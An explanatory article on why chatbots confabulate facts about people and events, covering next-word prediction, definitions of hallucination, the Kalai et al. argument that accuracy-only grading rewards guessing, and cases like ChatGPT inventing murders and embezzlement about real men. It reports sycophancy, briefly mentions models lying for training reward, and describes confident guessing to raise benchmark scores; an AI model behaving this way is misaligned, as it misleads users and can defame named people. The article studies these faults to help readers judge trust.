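# Why chatbots make up facts about people and events they were never told, and how far to trust them

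## What a chatbot has to go on, and what counts as confabulation

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022; others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use chatbots to draft letters, look up facts, and ask about their own families, jobs and quarrels. The replies are fluent, but some contain statements that are false or that the program had no information to support, such as a court case that never took place, an illness a politician never had, or the reason a friend stopped calling. Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations. Some prefer "confabulations", a term from neurology for the false memories that fill gaps in certain patients' recall.

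### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every chatbot contains a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word-piece. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives a rough account of the procedure. Training gives each word a set of coordinates, something like an address, in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. "Dog" and "cat" might share a coordinate on a dimension for suitability as pets and differ on one for the noises animals make, which makes "dogs bark" a likely phrase and "cats bark" an unlikely one. Given the words "The dog barks at the", the model computes how probable each continuation is ("cat", say, or "postman"), and a randomising step picks one of the probable ones. The program adds that word to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of the randomising step, the same question can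 get different answers.

The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, rather than a library of sentences to consult. The model correctly completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because those words occur together in the training text far more often than the same sentence with "Berlin". When many texts agree and are mostly right, the probable continuation is usually true. But the model still produces a continuation about a person whom hardly any text mentions, without that support. This is the basis of the statistical explanation for invented facts.

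After pretraining, a model does little more than continue text. To make it converse, developers train it further, partly by having people rate sample replies and then adjusting the model's parameters to make replies like the better-rated ones more likely. Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, according to the research review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026). One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

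A model's parameters ordinarily stop changing when training ends, at a date called the training cutoff. The cutoff matters less for private events, because a funeral ten years ago is as absent from the parameters as one held after the cutoff if the developers collected no text about it. Anything recent or personal has to reach the model through its context, which is everything it can read while writing a reply: the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, stored notes and search results.

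### Where a statement about a person can come from

What a chatbot says about a person can therefore come from several sources. It learns a lot from training about famous people and about how people generally behave. It can also use whatever the user mentions. Some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations, and many can search the web and add the results to the context. When none of these sources contains a particular detail, the chatbot guesses by predicting something likely.

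Müller and colleagues conclude from the literature that giving a model documents retrieved by a search reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. They add that cited sources may raise a user's confidence more than the answer's reliability, because "a citation is easier to display than to verify".

The finished text also doesn't show which origin a sentence had. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), a group working in psychiatry and neuroscience, point out that language models lack robust source tracking.

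Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister left their father's funeral early and has not answered her texts for nine days. She asks whether her sister is angry about the will. Here is an invented but ordinary reply, with the origin of each sentence beside it.

| Sentence in the reply | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry about your father, and that your sister hasn't answered you for nine days." | The woman's message |
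| "Many people pull away from their families while they grieve." | Training |
| "You're also the executor of the will." | A stored note: she mentioned this in a conversation last spring |
| "Once a court in England grants probate, anyone can order a copy of a will." | A web search |
| "Your father left you the house, and that put distance between the two of you." | A guess |
| "Your sister is angry about the will, and the silence is how she shows it." | A guess, with the woman's question as its starting point |
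| "Give her a month, and don't text again until she gets in touch." | Training, which contains a lot of advice like this, applied to the two guesses above |

The woman sees only the left-hand column. She can work out some of the right-hand column, because she knows she never mentioned a house, but she can work out very little about the anger. She already suspected it, and the chatbot now presents it to her as a finding.

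### Five kinds of claim

The sentences also differ in what it would take to find out whether they are true.

The rule about probate is a public fact, and so, loosely, is the remark about grief. People have published on both, so the training data may contain the answer and a search may find it. Some facts about individuals are public too, though the record can be thin. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose such cases in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little else about them online, then split the biographies into 150 factual claims and labelled each one true or false by hand.

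The nine days of silence are a private detail that the user stated. The chatbot can repeat it correctly or garble it, but it can't check whether it is true because it has only her account. She may have miscounted, and a cousin who was at the funeral might dispute that the sister left early.

The house is a private fact that nobody stated. The will contains a definite answer, and the woman may well have read it, but the program has no access to it. Skill at prediction can only improve the odds of a correct guess, since plenty of parents own houses. Private facts can become public, and the reply contains an example, because a stranger can look up the terms of the will once the court grants probate.

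The claim that the sister is angry is about another person's thoughts or motives. No document settles it, and the woman herself does not know. She could ask her sister, who is far better placed than anyone else to say, though even the sister's account could be wrong in places. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) discusses a classic experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they cited softness or colour, and nobody mentioned position.

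The instruction to wait a month is advice. It isn't true or false in the way the sentence about the house is, but it is only as good as the other claims it rests on. If the sister is ill, has lost her phone, or left the funeral because she could not stop crying, a month without a word from the woman is close to the worst option. The woman is also most likely to act on this part of the reply.

### Hallucination and confabulation

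A hallucination, as the term is used here, is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. There is no agreed definition. Early researchers on computer-generated text used the word for output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing something absent from the article. The term now also covers factual errors of every sort, faulty reasoning and contradictions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty and four reported having done so in their own work.

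Kim and colleagues want "hallucination" to mean only confident incorrectness. If the reply had been "I don't know who inherited what, but perhaps the house went to you", they would not count it as a hallucination, even if the house went to the sister. This distinction is practical because a hedge, unlike a flat assertion, gives the reader a cue to check.

A confabulation is a hallucination in which the model lacks the information and produces a plausible answer in its place. The term goes back to the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. According to the historical summary in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer in 1901 separated spontaneous, dream-like confabulations from what he called confabulations of embarrassment, which cover a gap in the patient's memory. Chatbot confabulation is closer to the second kind.

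Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he believes he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. To explain how he has four children after so short a marriage, he says they were adopted, which is also untrue. Henry does not intend to deceive anyone. He says what he believes, and his second answer is a sensible defence of the first.

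Much clinical confabulation is more ordinary than this, which makes it hard to catch. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing, because the story was plausible and only someone who knew MG's situation could have faulted it. A person reading a chatbot's reply about her own life can spot inventions more easily than the radiologist could, but she loses most of that advantage when the reply turns to what her sister is thinking.

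Researchers disagree about whether either medical word suits a machine. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) was an early proposal to change the metaphor. De Boer and colleagues give the main reason, which is that to hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing. They would keep the word for speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. They think "confabulation" fits text better because it means filling a gap plausibly and without intent to deceive. They limit the comparison to behaviour. Henry has a damaged memory of his own life, whereas the chatbot never had such a memory. Many researchers would rather drop the medical vocabulary, although "hallucination" remains in common use. In one survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40 per cent preferred "fabrication".

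In machine learning, the word "confabulation" also has narrower, conflicting meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the randomising step. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. To detect confabulations, they ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers scatter. The entropy is zero if ten answers all have the same meaning, and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of two) if they split evenly between two meanings. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic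 Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the word in much the same way, for an answer that a model produces without sufficient knowledge and that tends to vary or contradict itself when the question is repeated.

Kim and colleagues define confabulation in almost the opposite way. They put a question to a model in many equivalent wordings and under different settings. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, because the model probably lacks the relevant information or can't retrieve it. If at least one wording brings out the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model had the information. The sotorasib error, the earlier paper's standard example of a confabulation, is a semantic illusion by this test. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. Trying more wordings can change the label from confabulation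 to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, and the labels settle after about ten wordings.

Neither narrow sense helps the woman much. If she asked ten times, the chatbot might well change its answer about the inheritance, from the house to the savings to an equal split, and that variation would be a fair warning. But it could repeat the sentence about anger all ten times, because her question mentions anger and the will each time, and the repetition wouldn't make the sentence any better supported. The test with many wordings needs an answer key, and nobody has one for the sister's state of mind. The older, gap-filling sense is the useful one for questions about private lives.

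### Lies, bullshit, false premises and inferences

A liar asserts something he believes to be false and wants his listener to believe it. Bortolotti uses this to distinguish deception from confabulation, since people who confabulate believe their own story. A chatbot's output can contradict information the model does contain, and Farquhar and colleagues set aside, as a separate mechanism, cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward it received in training. The house doesn't require that explanation, because the program has no correct version of the will to conceal.

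The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed in 2024 that "bullshit" is the right word. They took it from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, pays no attention to the truth. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true, and a language model's output qualifies because the model has no attitudes at all. They call this "soft" bullshit to distinguish it from the "hard" sort, in which the speaker also wants to mislead the audience about their aims.

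Fisher accepts the comparison in part. Rocks have no attitudes either, but nobody accuses them of bullshitting, because a thing without intentions isn't a speaker. Fisher gets around this by redefining bullshitting as answering a request for facts with a statement that hasn't first been assessed for truth. By this definition, a model can bullshit but doesn't have to, given suitable guardrails. The evidence is a small experiment with a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave a full account, including obscuring foliage, photographers and a soaked but good-natured Major. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. One prompt on two occasions is slim evidence, and the cause of the change is unknown, but it shows that chatbots don't inevitably invent answers to this sort of question.

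Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds Fisher's reply and two others incomplete, and argues that the charge of bullshit has implausible implications and harms education by undercutting efforts to teach sensible use. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that the true and false sentences come out of the same process, with no special malfunction when the program reaches the house. The medical words obscure this. But "bullshit" therefore applies to all seven sentences, including the accurate one about the nine days, so it doesn't help somebody reading the reply decide which of them to doubt.

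The pond story mixes invention with a different fault, the repetition of a user's false premise. The fall was in the prompt, but the chatbot confabulated the foliage and the photographers. De Boer and colleagues report that prompts with a built-in assumption, such as a request to explain why vaccines cause autism, make confident false answers more likely, much as leading questions do with eyewitnesses. They also mention the old trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" although they know that Noah built the ark, and language models can make the same slip. The experts disagree again about how to classify it. De Boer and colleagues list it under confabulation, while Kim and colleagues use it as their model of a semantic illusion, since the person or program has the right information and fails to apply it. If the sisters' silence has really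 lasted six days, a reply that mentions nine days and adds that the sister has opened the messages repeats the woman's mistake and makes up the second detail.

The remaining sentence, about anger, is an unsupported inference rather than a repetition or a pure invention. Such a conclusion may be true, but the available information does not establish it. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) lists a similar error, which it calls circumstantial inference. When models summarise conversations, they sometimes include information that no speaker stated but that circumstantial evidence in the conversation suggests. Speakers often leave such things out because they assume that everyone present already knows them. A family friend who fills in what the woman left unsaid may be drawing on twenty years of knowing the sister, while a chatbot has only two sentences and a question to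 go on.

Anger about the will would explain your sister's early departure and nine days of silence, but so would grief, illness, an old quarrel with somebody else at the funeral, or shame at having left. "Your sister may be angry about the will" would be a fair statement of one possibility. "Your sister is angry about the will" presents the same inference as a fact, which meets the definition of a hallucination even if it turns out to be correct. The line between inference and confabulation is not always sharp. People seldom ask about anger over a will that treated everyone alike, so a chatbot might have grounds to infer that the will was unequal, but not that it involved a house.

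### A lucky guess, a copied error and a misleading truth

Suppose the father did leave the woman the house. Older clinical definitions would not count her claim as a confabulation, because it would be true. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, quotes several that require falsity, including "false verbal statement about facts". He thinks this is a mistake and argues that a confabulation can be true, which he calls veridical confabulation. In some experiments, researchers induce people to remember a childhood event that never took place, typically getting lost in a shopping mall. If a subject really had been lost in a mall, the same process would have produced a true memory, but that memory would have been no more trustworthy. Bortolotti also concludes that confabulations can be true, because their distinguishing feature is that they are ill-grounded in evidence,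 and an ill-grounded claim can be true by accident.

Unlike the philosophers' definitions, the machine-learning ones mostly exclude lucky guesses. Farquhar and colleagues require the claim to be wrong, and Kim and colleagues leave any question answered correctly at the first attempt out of their count of hallucinations. That is reasonable for scoring a test with an answer key, but the philosophers' approach is more useful to a person deciding how far to rely on a reply. The woman who recognises the house as correct may conclude that the program is well informed about her family, and give more weight to the sentence about anger that follows. The lucky guess would then have done more harm than a wrong one, because she would have noticed the mistake.

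Suppose that the web page behind the probate sentence is wrong, and that the chatbot has reproduced its error faithfully. This is not confabulation, because there was no gap to fill. De Boer and colleagues treat the parallel case of a model trained on data with errors as one in which the model is simply misinformed. Whether the sentence is a hallucination depends on the standard of comparison. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) holds that every definition must settle, explicitly or implicitly, what counts as the truth for the task, which parts of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The sentence would be faithful if the woman had asked for a summary of the page, but she wanted to know the law, and by that standard it is a plausible falsehood presented as fact. The same reasoning applies to a stored note that was wrong when the program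 saved it.

Finally, a reply might say only that the sister has not answered for nine days and that people who are angry often go quiet. Both statements are true, and neither is a guess. But the reply leaves out that people who are grieving, ill or ashamed often go quiet too, so the woman will probably come away believing that her sister is angry. This is not confident incorrectness, because nothing in the reply is incorrect. It is still hallucination as Müller and colleagues define it, since they include output that is merely misleading. That is a very broad use of the word, but there are signs that users notice the problem. In a supervised session, 193 people wrote prompts meant to provoke hallucinations and then rated the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. Factual accuracy averaged 0.34 and freedom from deceptive presentation only 0.09, though these ratings are impressions that nobody checked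 against the truth. Under a definition applied to each statement separately, the reply would not count as hallucination, and the woman would have to notice for herself that it mentions only one reason for silence.

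## Why rare facts about people and events get invented

In May 2025 four researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, although ChatGPT named the right university. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used these failures to introduce a mathematical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In the finished version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, they argue that pretraining produces such errors even if the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use afterwards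 reward a model for guessing.

### From producing statements to judging them

Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Someone who can't tell whether "Kalai was born on 3 July" is true can't reliably state his birthday either. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using a language model to classify statements as true or false, then reasoning from its classification mistakes to the mistakes it makes when producing statements.

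We can divide all plausible texts, leaving out gibberish, into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. We assume that each text has some probability of appearing in the source of the training data, and that this probability is zero for errors. This is generous, since real training data contains plenty of mistakes. The trained model assigns its own probability to each text, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

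The judge's task is called Is-It-Valid. Half the time it receives a text from the training source, which is valid, and half the time an error picked at random, and it has to tell which. The judge uses the language model in a simple way: it accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Write err(judge) for the share of texts on which it is wrong. Theorem 1 of the paper is then:

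err ≥ 2 × err(judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ (delta) measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total probability of those same texts in the training source.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid texts. Each error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the judge's test, because errors make up half the test and are equally likely. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. Now consider the case where the judge rejects valid texts that make up a fifth of the training source, and therefore a tenth of its test. If δ is small, the model also puts about a fifth of its probability on texts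 that the judge rejects. Hardly any of this can go to valid texts, since there are only |V| of them and each rejected one gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the judge's.

A birthday that never came up in training is the extreme case. Ignoring leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no information about which is right, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on the valid half of its test and right on the other half, which makes err(judge) 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 1/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, and both figures round to 99.73 per cent. The same chatbot can still spell correctly, because millions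 of examples follow the same spelling rules. The judge is almost never wrong about spelling, so the lower bound drops to about zero.

A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Suppose a tenth of the answers in the training source are "I don't know". The program gives that answer a probability of 1 where the source gives it 0.1, so δ is 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound. But pretraining optimises a model to predict the training text, and such a program does that very badly. When δ is large, a developer could improve the model's predictions just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down together, and training tends to make improvements that simple. Charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4, and that Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely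 matched its accuracy after pretraining, and matched it less well after later training.

### Facts that appear once

To get a figure for birthdays from the theorem, we need to know how often a model will be asked a question whose answer wasn't in its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of probability. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log is about 20 per cent.

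The same goes for birthdays. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20 per cent of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday is not in the data. The model can only guess these, and nearly every guess will be wrong, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

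The birthdays mentioned only once matter because they indicate how many other birthdays the training data missed. The result doesn't mean that the model gets the once-mentioned birthdays wrong, since an ideal learner would memorise all of them. The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people.

The exact result, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

err ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

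Here, s is the share of training examples that contain a fact mentioned only once, N is the number of training examples, and W is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20 per cent and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, which leaves a lower bound of 18.9 per cent before subtracting δ. With only a million examples, the bound falls below 8 per cent, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data.

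The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the key step of the proof. What a model learns can't depend on birthdays it never saw, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. No training method can do better than chance on a date that hasn't been drawn yet. The supplement also describes a well-calibrated learner that memorises what it has seen, guesses evenly about the rest, and has an error rate of almost exactly s, so the bound can't be raised by much.

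The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contains no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, with only one way of writing it, or else "I don't know", which also counts as valid.
- The correct answers are random and unrelated to one another.
- Users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data does.
- The model has been through pretraining only, so that δ is small.

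Kalai and colleagues admit that the fourth assumption is unrealistic, and they expect more errors where it fails. The third assumption matters for private life, because most facts about people are less random than a birthday. Many parents leave a house to a child, so a guess about a will is right more often than one time in 365. The general relation seems to hold outside the theory too, since the paper cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support it.

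Rarity doesn't explain every invention. Made-up references have been a notorious failing of chatbots, even though publications are mentioned in many places, including authors' websites and other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this failing to a different weakness, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. They explain miscounted letters in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 reads "DEEPSEEK" as four chunks, D, EEP, SEE and K, and when they asked it how many Ds the word contains, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. A related model that spells the word out before answering gets it right.

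### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

Developers could in principle train a pretrained model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Later training does reduce hallucination considerably, but chatbots still guess sometimes. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. It stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them said it didn't know or asked for context.

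They attribute this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, so if two models know the same amount, the one that guesses when unsure will tend to score higher.

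A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. If an error costs one point, the same guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, and abstaining is better. More generally, let p be the chance that the guess is right and L the penalty for an error. The guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. Giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

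Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 20.6 per cent and its GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 per cent of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8 per cent, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. When the instructions asked for a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini almost never abstained and became the more accurate of the two, with 21.8 per cent correct to o4-mini's 20.2 per cent.

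The researchers then tested whether a simple remedy would look like an improvement to a developer watching the scores. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers, submitted the first if they were consistent, and otherwise abstained.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
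| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The columns for wrong answers are the difference between two scores that the paper reports, so rounding may put them out by a point.)

The check cut errors by a third to two thirds but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. The share of answers that passed the check but were still wrong is more useful to a user. It was about 13 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

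Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question itself. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised all four models' scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Scores also rose slightly with no penalty, but that gain came from a different procedure. Abstaining was ruled out, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers. Models were still overconfident when the penalty was stated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

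The case for blaming grading is weaker than the case for blaming pretraining. The paper shows that the usual tests reward guessing and that a particular remedy looks bad under them, but it doesn't compare models trained with each kind of scoring. OpenAI concedes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid a chatbot that keeps saying it doesn't know, and they would still have it if the tests changed. Still, the trade-off between answering more questions and making more errors keeps appearing in practice. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without web access, its model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score.

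### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers think no amount of retraining or regrading could remove the fault entirely. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function that turns an input text into an output text, and the truth as another such function, with exactly one correct output for every input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the correct one for at least one input.

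The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It starts with two numbered lists, one of all the models at every stage of training and one of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to question 10 must differ from the outputs of all of models 1 to 10, and the same rule applies to every other question, then each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument works for any list of models that a program could generate, and one such list includes every language model now in use.

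The proof correctly shows that, for any model, one can construct a hypothetical set of correct answers that the model fails to match. This is a different problem from a chatbot making up a birthday, and it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about the actual world. More importantly, the proof allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output.

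Kalai and colleagues reply with the example of a program that has a database of answers to questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and that answers "I don't know" to anything else. It never states a falsehood. Xu and colleagues would still say that it hallucinates, but only in a sense of the word that few users would recognise. Kalai had earlier co-written a 2024 paper called *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but its bound applies to models that are calibrated in the way pretraining makes them, and later training can change that calibration.

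So the reply succeeds, although the program in it is nearly useless. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce much valid output. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check withheld 19 wrong answers per 100 questions from Gemini 3 Pro's users, but also 10 right ones. A better signal of when the model lacks an answer would reduce this loss of right answers, and researchers have found partial signals of this kind inside the models. A chatbot will therefore inevitably lack correct answers to some questions, but it doesn't have to answer them anyway. When the woman asked about her father's will, the chatbot could easily have told her the truth, "I don't know what it says."

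### False statements about named people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the privacy group noyb filed with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen does have three sons, and the reply named his home town correctly. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether these correct details came from the training data or were lucky guesses. Even the false details follow a pattern, since 21 years is the longest ordinary prison sentence in Norway.

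*Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in the US state of Georgia, arose after ChatGPT made up the contents of a document it had not been given. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a website about firearms, was using ChatGPT to follow a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages that Riehl pasted in from the complaint. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it first replied that it had no internet access. He tried the link again, and ChatGPT described a different lawsuit, in which the foundation's founder accused Mark Walters of embezzling money as its treasurer and chief financial officer. The foundation, its founder and Walters, a radio host who talks about gun rights, are all real, but Walters had no part in the real lawsuit and had never held either post. The court ruled in OpenAI's favour in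 May 2025.

In both replies the true details make the false ones harder to doubt. A stranger who checked Holmen's home town, or whether the foundation existed, would have found that ChatGPT was right about them. Walters' case also shows how much the context matters, because ChatGPT was accurate about the complaint when it was given the text but invented an accusation when it wasn't.

### Events after the cutoff, and what search repairs

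Something that happens after the training cutoff isn't mentioned in the training data, so a model without search must abstain or guess, and what used to be true makes a convincing guess. Searching the web often helps a lot. Noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped describing Holmen as a murderer once it began looking people up online. But a search can only find what people have published, and on the day of an event that may be very little, or wrong.

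In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT with a neutrally worded question about each claim it was checking. It asked each question just before it published its own article on the claim, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from these figures.

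Many of the errors were about pictures and videos. Grok misidentified a video of a fire beside Glasgow's Central Station as footage of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv, and added a street name, a date and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted it first. All of this was wrong, but the detail made it sound like the result of a search.

Once Full Fact's articles were online, the chatbots often corrected themselves and cited the articles. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window later rejected it. But two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok replaced one mistake with another. It had rightly said that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country, but it falsely quoted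 Mamdani as saying that the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok dropped the false quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. That was true until January 2026, so the error may have come from older training data, though Full Fact doesn't trace its source.

A chatbot can also pick up falsehoods from search results. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. But it then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

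The companies objected to the method. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a channel for developers. When Google repeated the questions on its own website, it said, the claims "were consistently debunked". OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel, and added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. These objections are fair if the trial is used to measure today's apps. But users paste links too, and a chatbot that can't see the linked content should say so.

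A larger audit found the same mixture of gains and losses. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025 the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, while the share of replies repeating the falsehood rose from 18 to 35 per cent. The remaining share, replies that corrected the falsehood, rose from 51 to 65 per cent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both changes to web access and to developers making chatbots answer more often. In effect, of every 31 prompts the chatbots had once declined, 14 now received correct answers and 17 received false ones.

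### Current rates, and what they divide by what

Developers and testing firms publish "hallucination rates" that differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they calculate the rates by dividing different quantities. The most useful current source is a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. At launch, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, scoring barely above zero on the test's main measure (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

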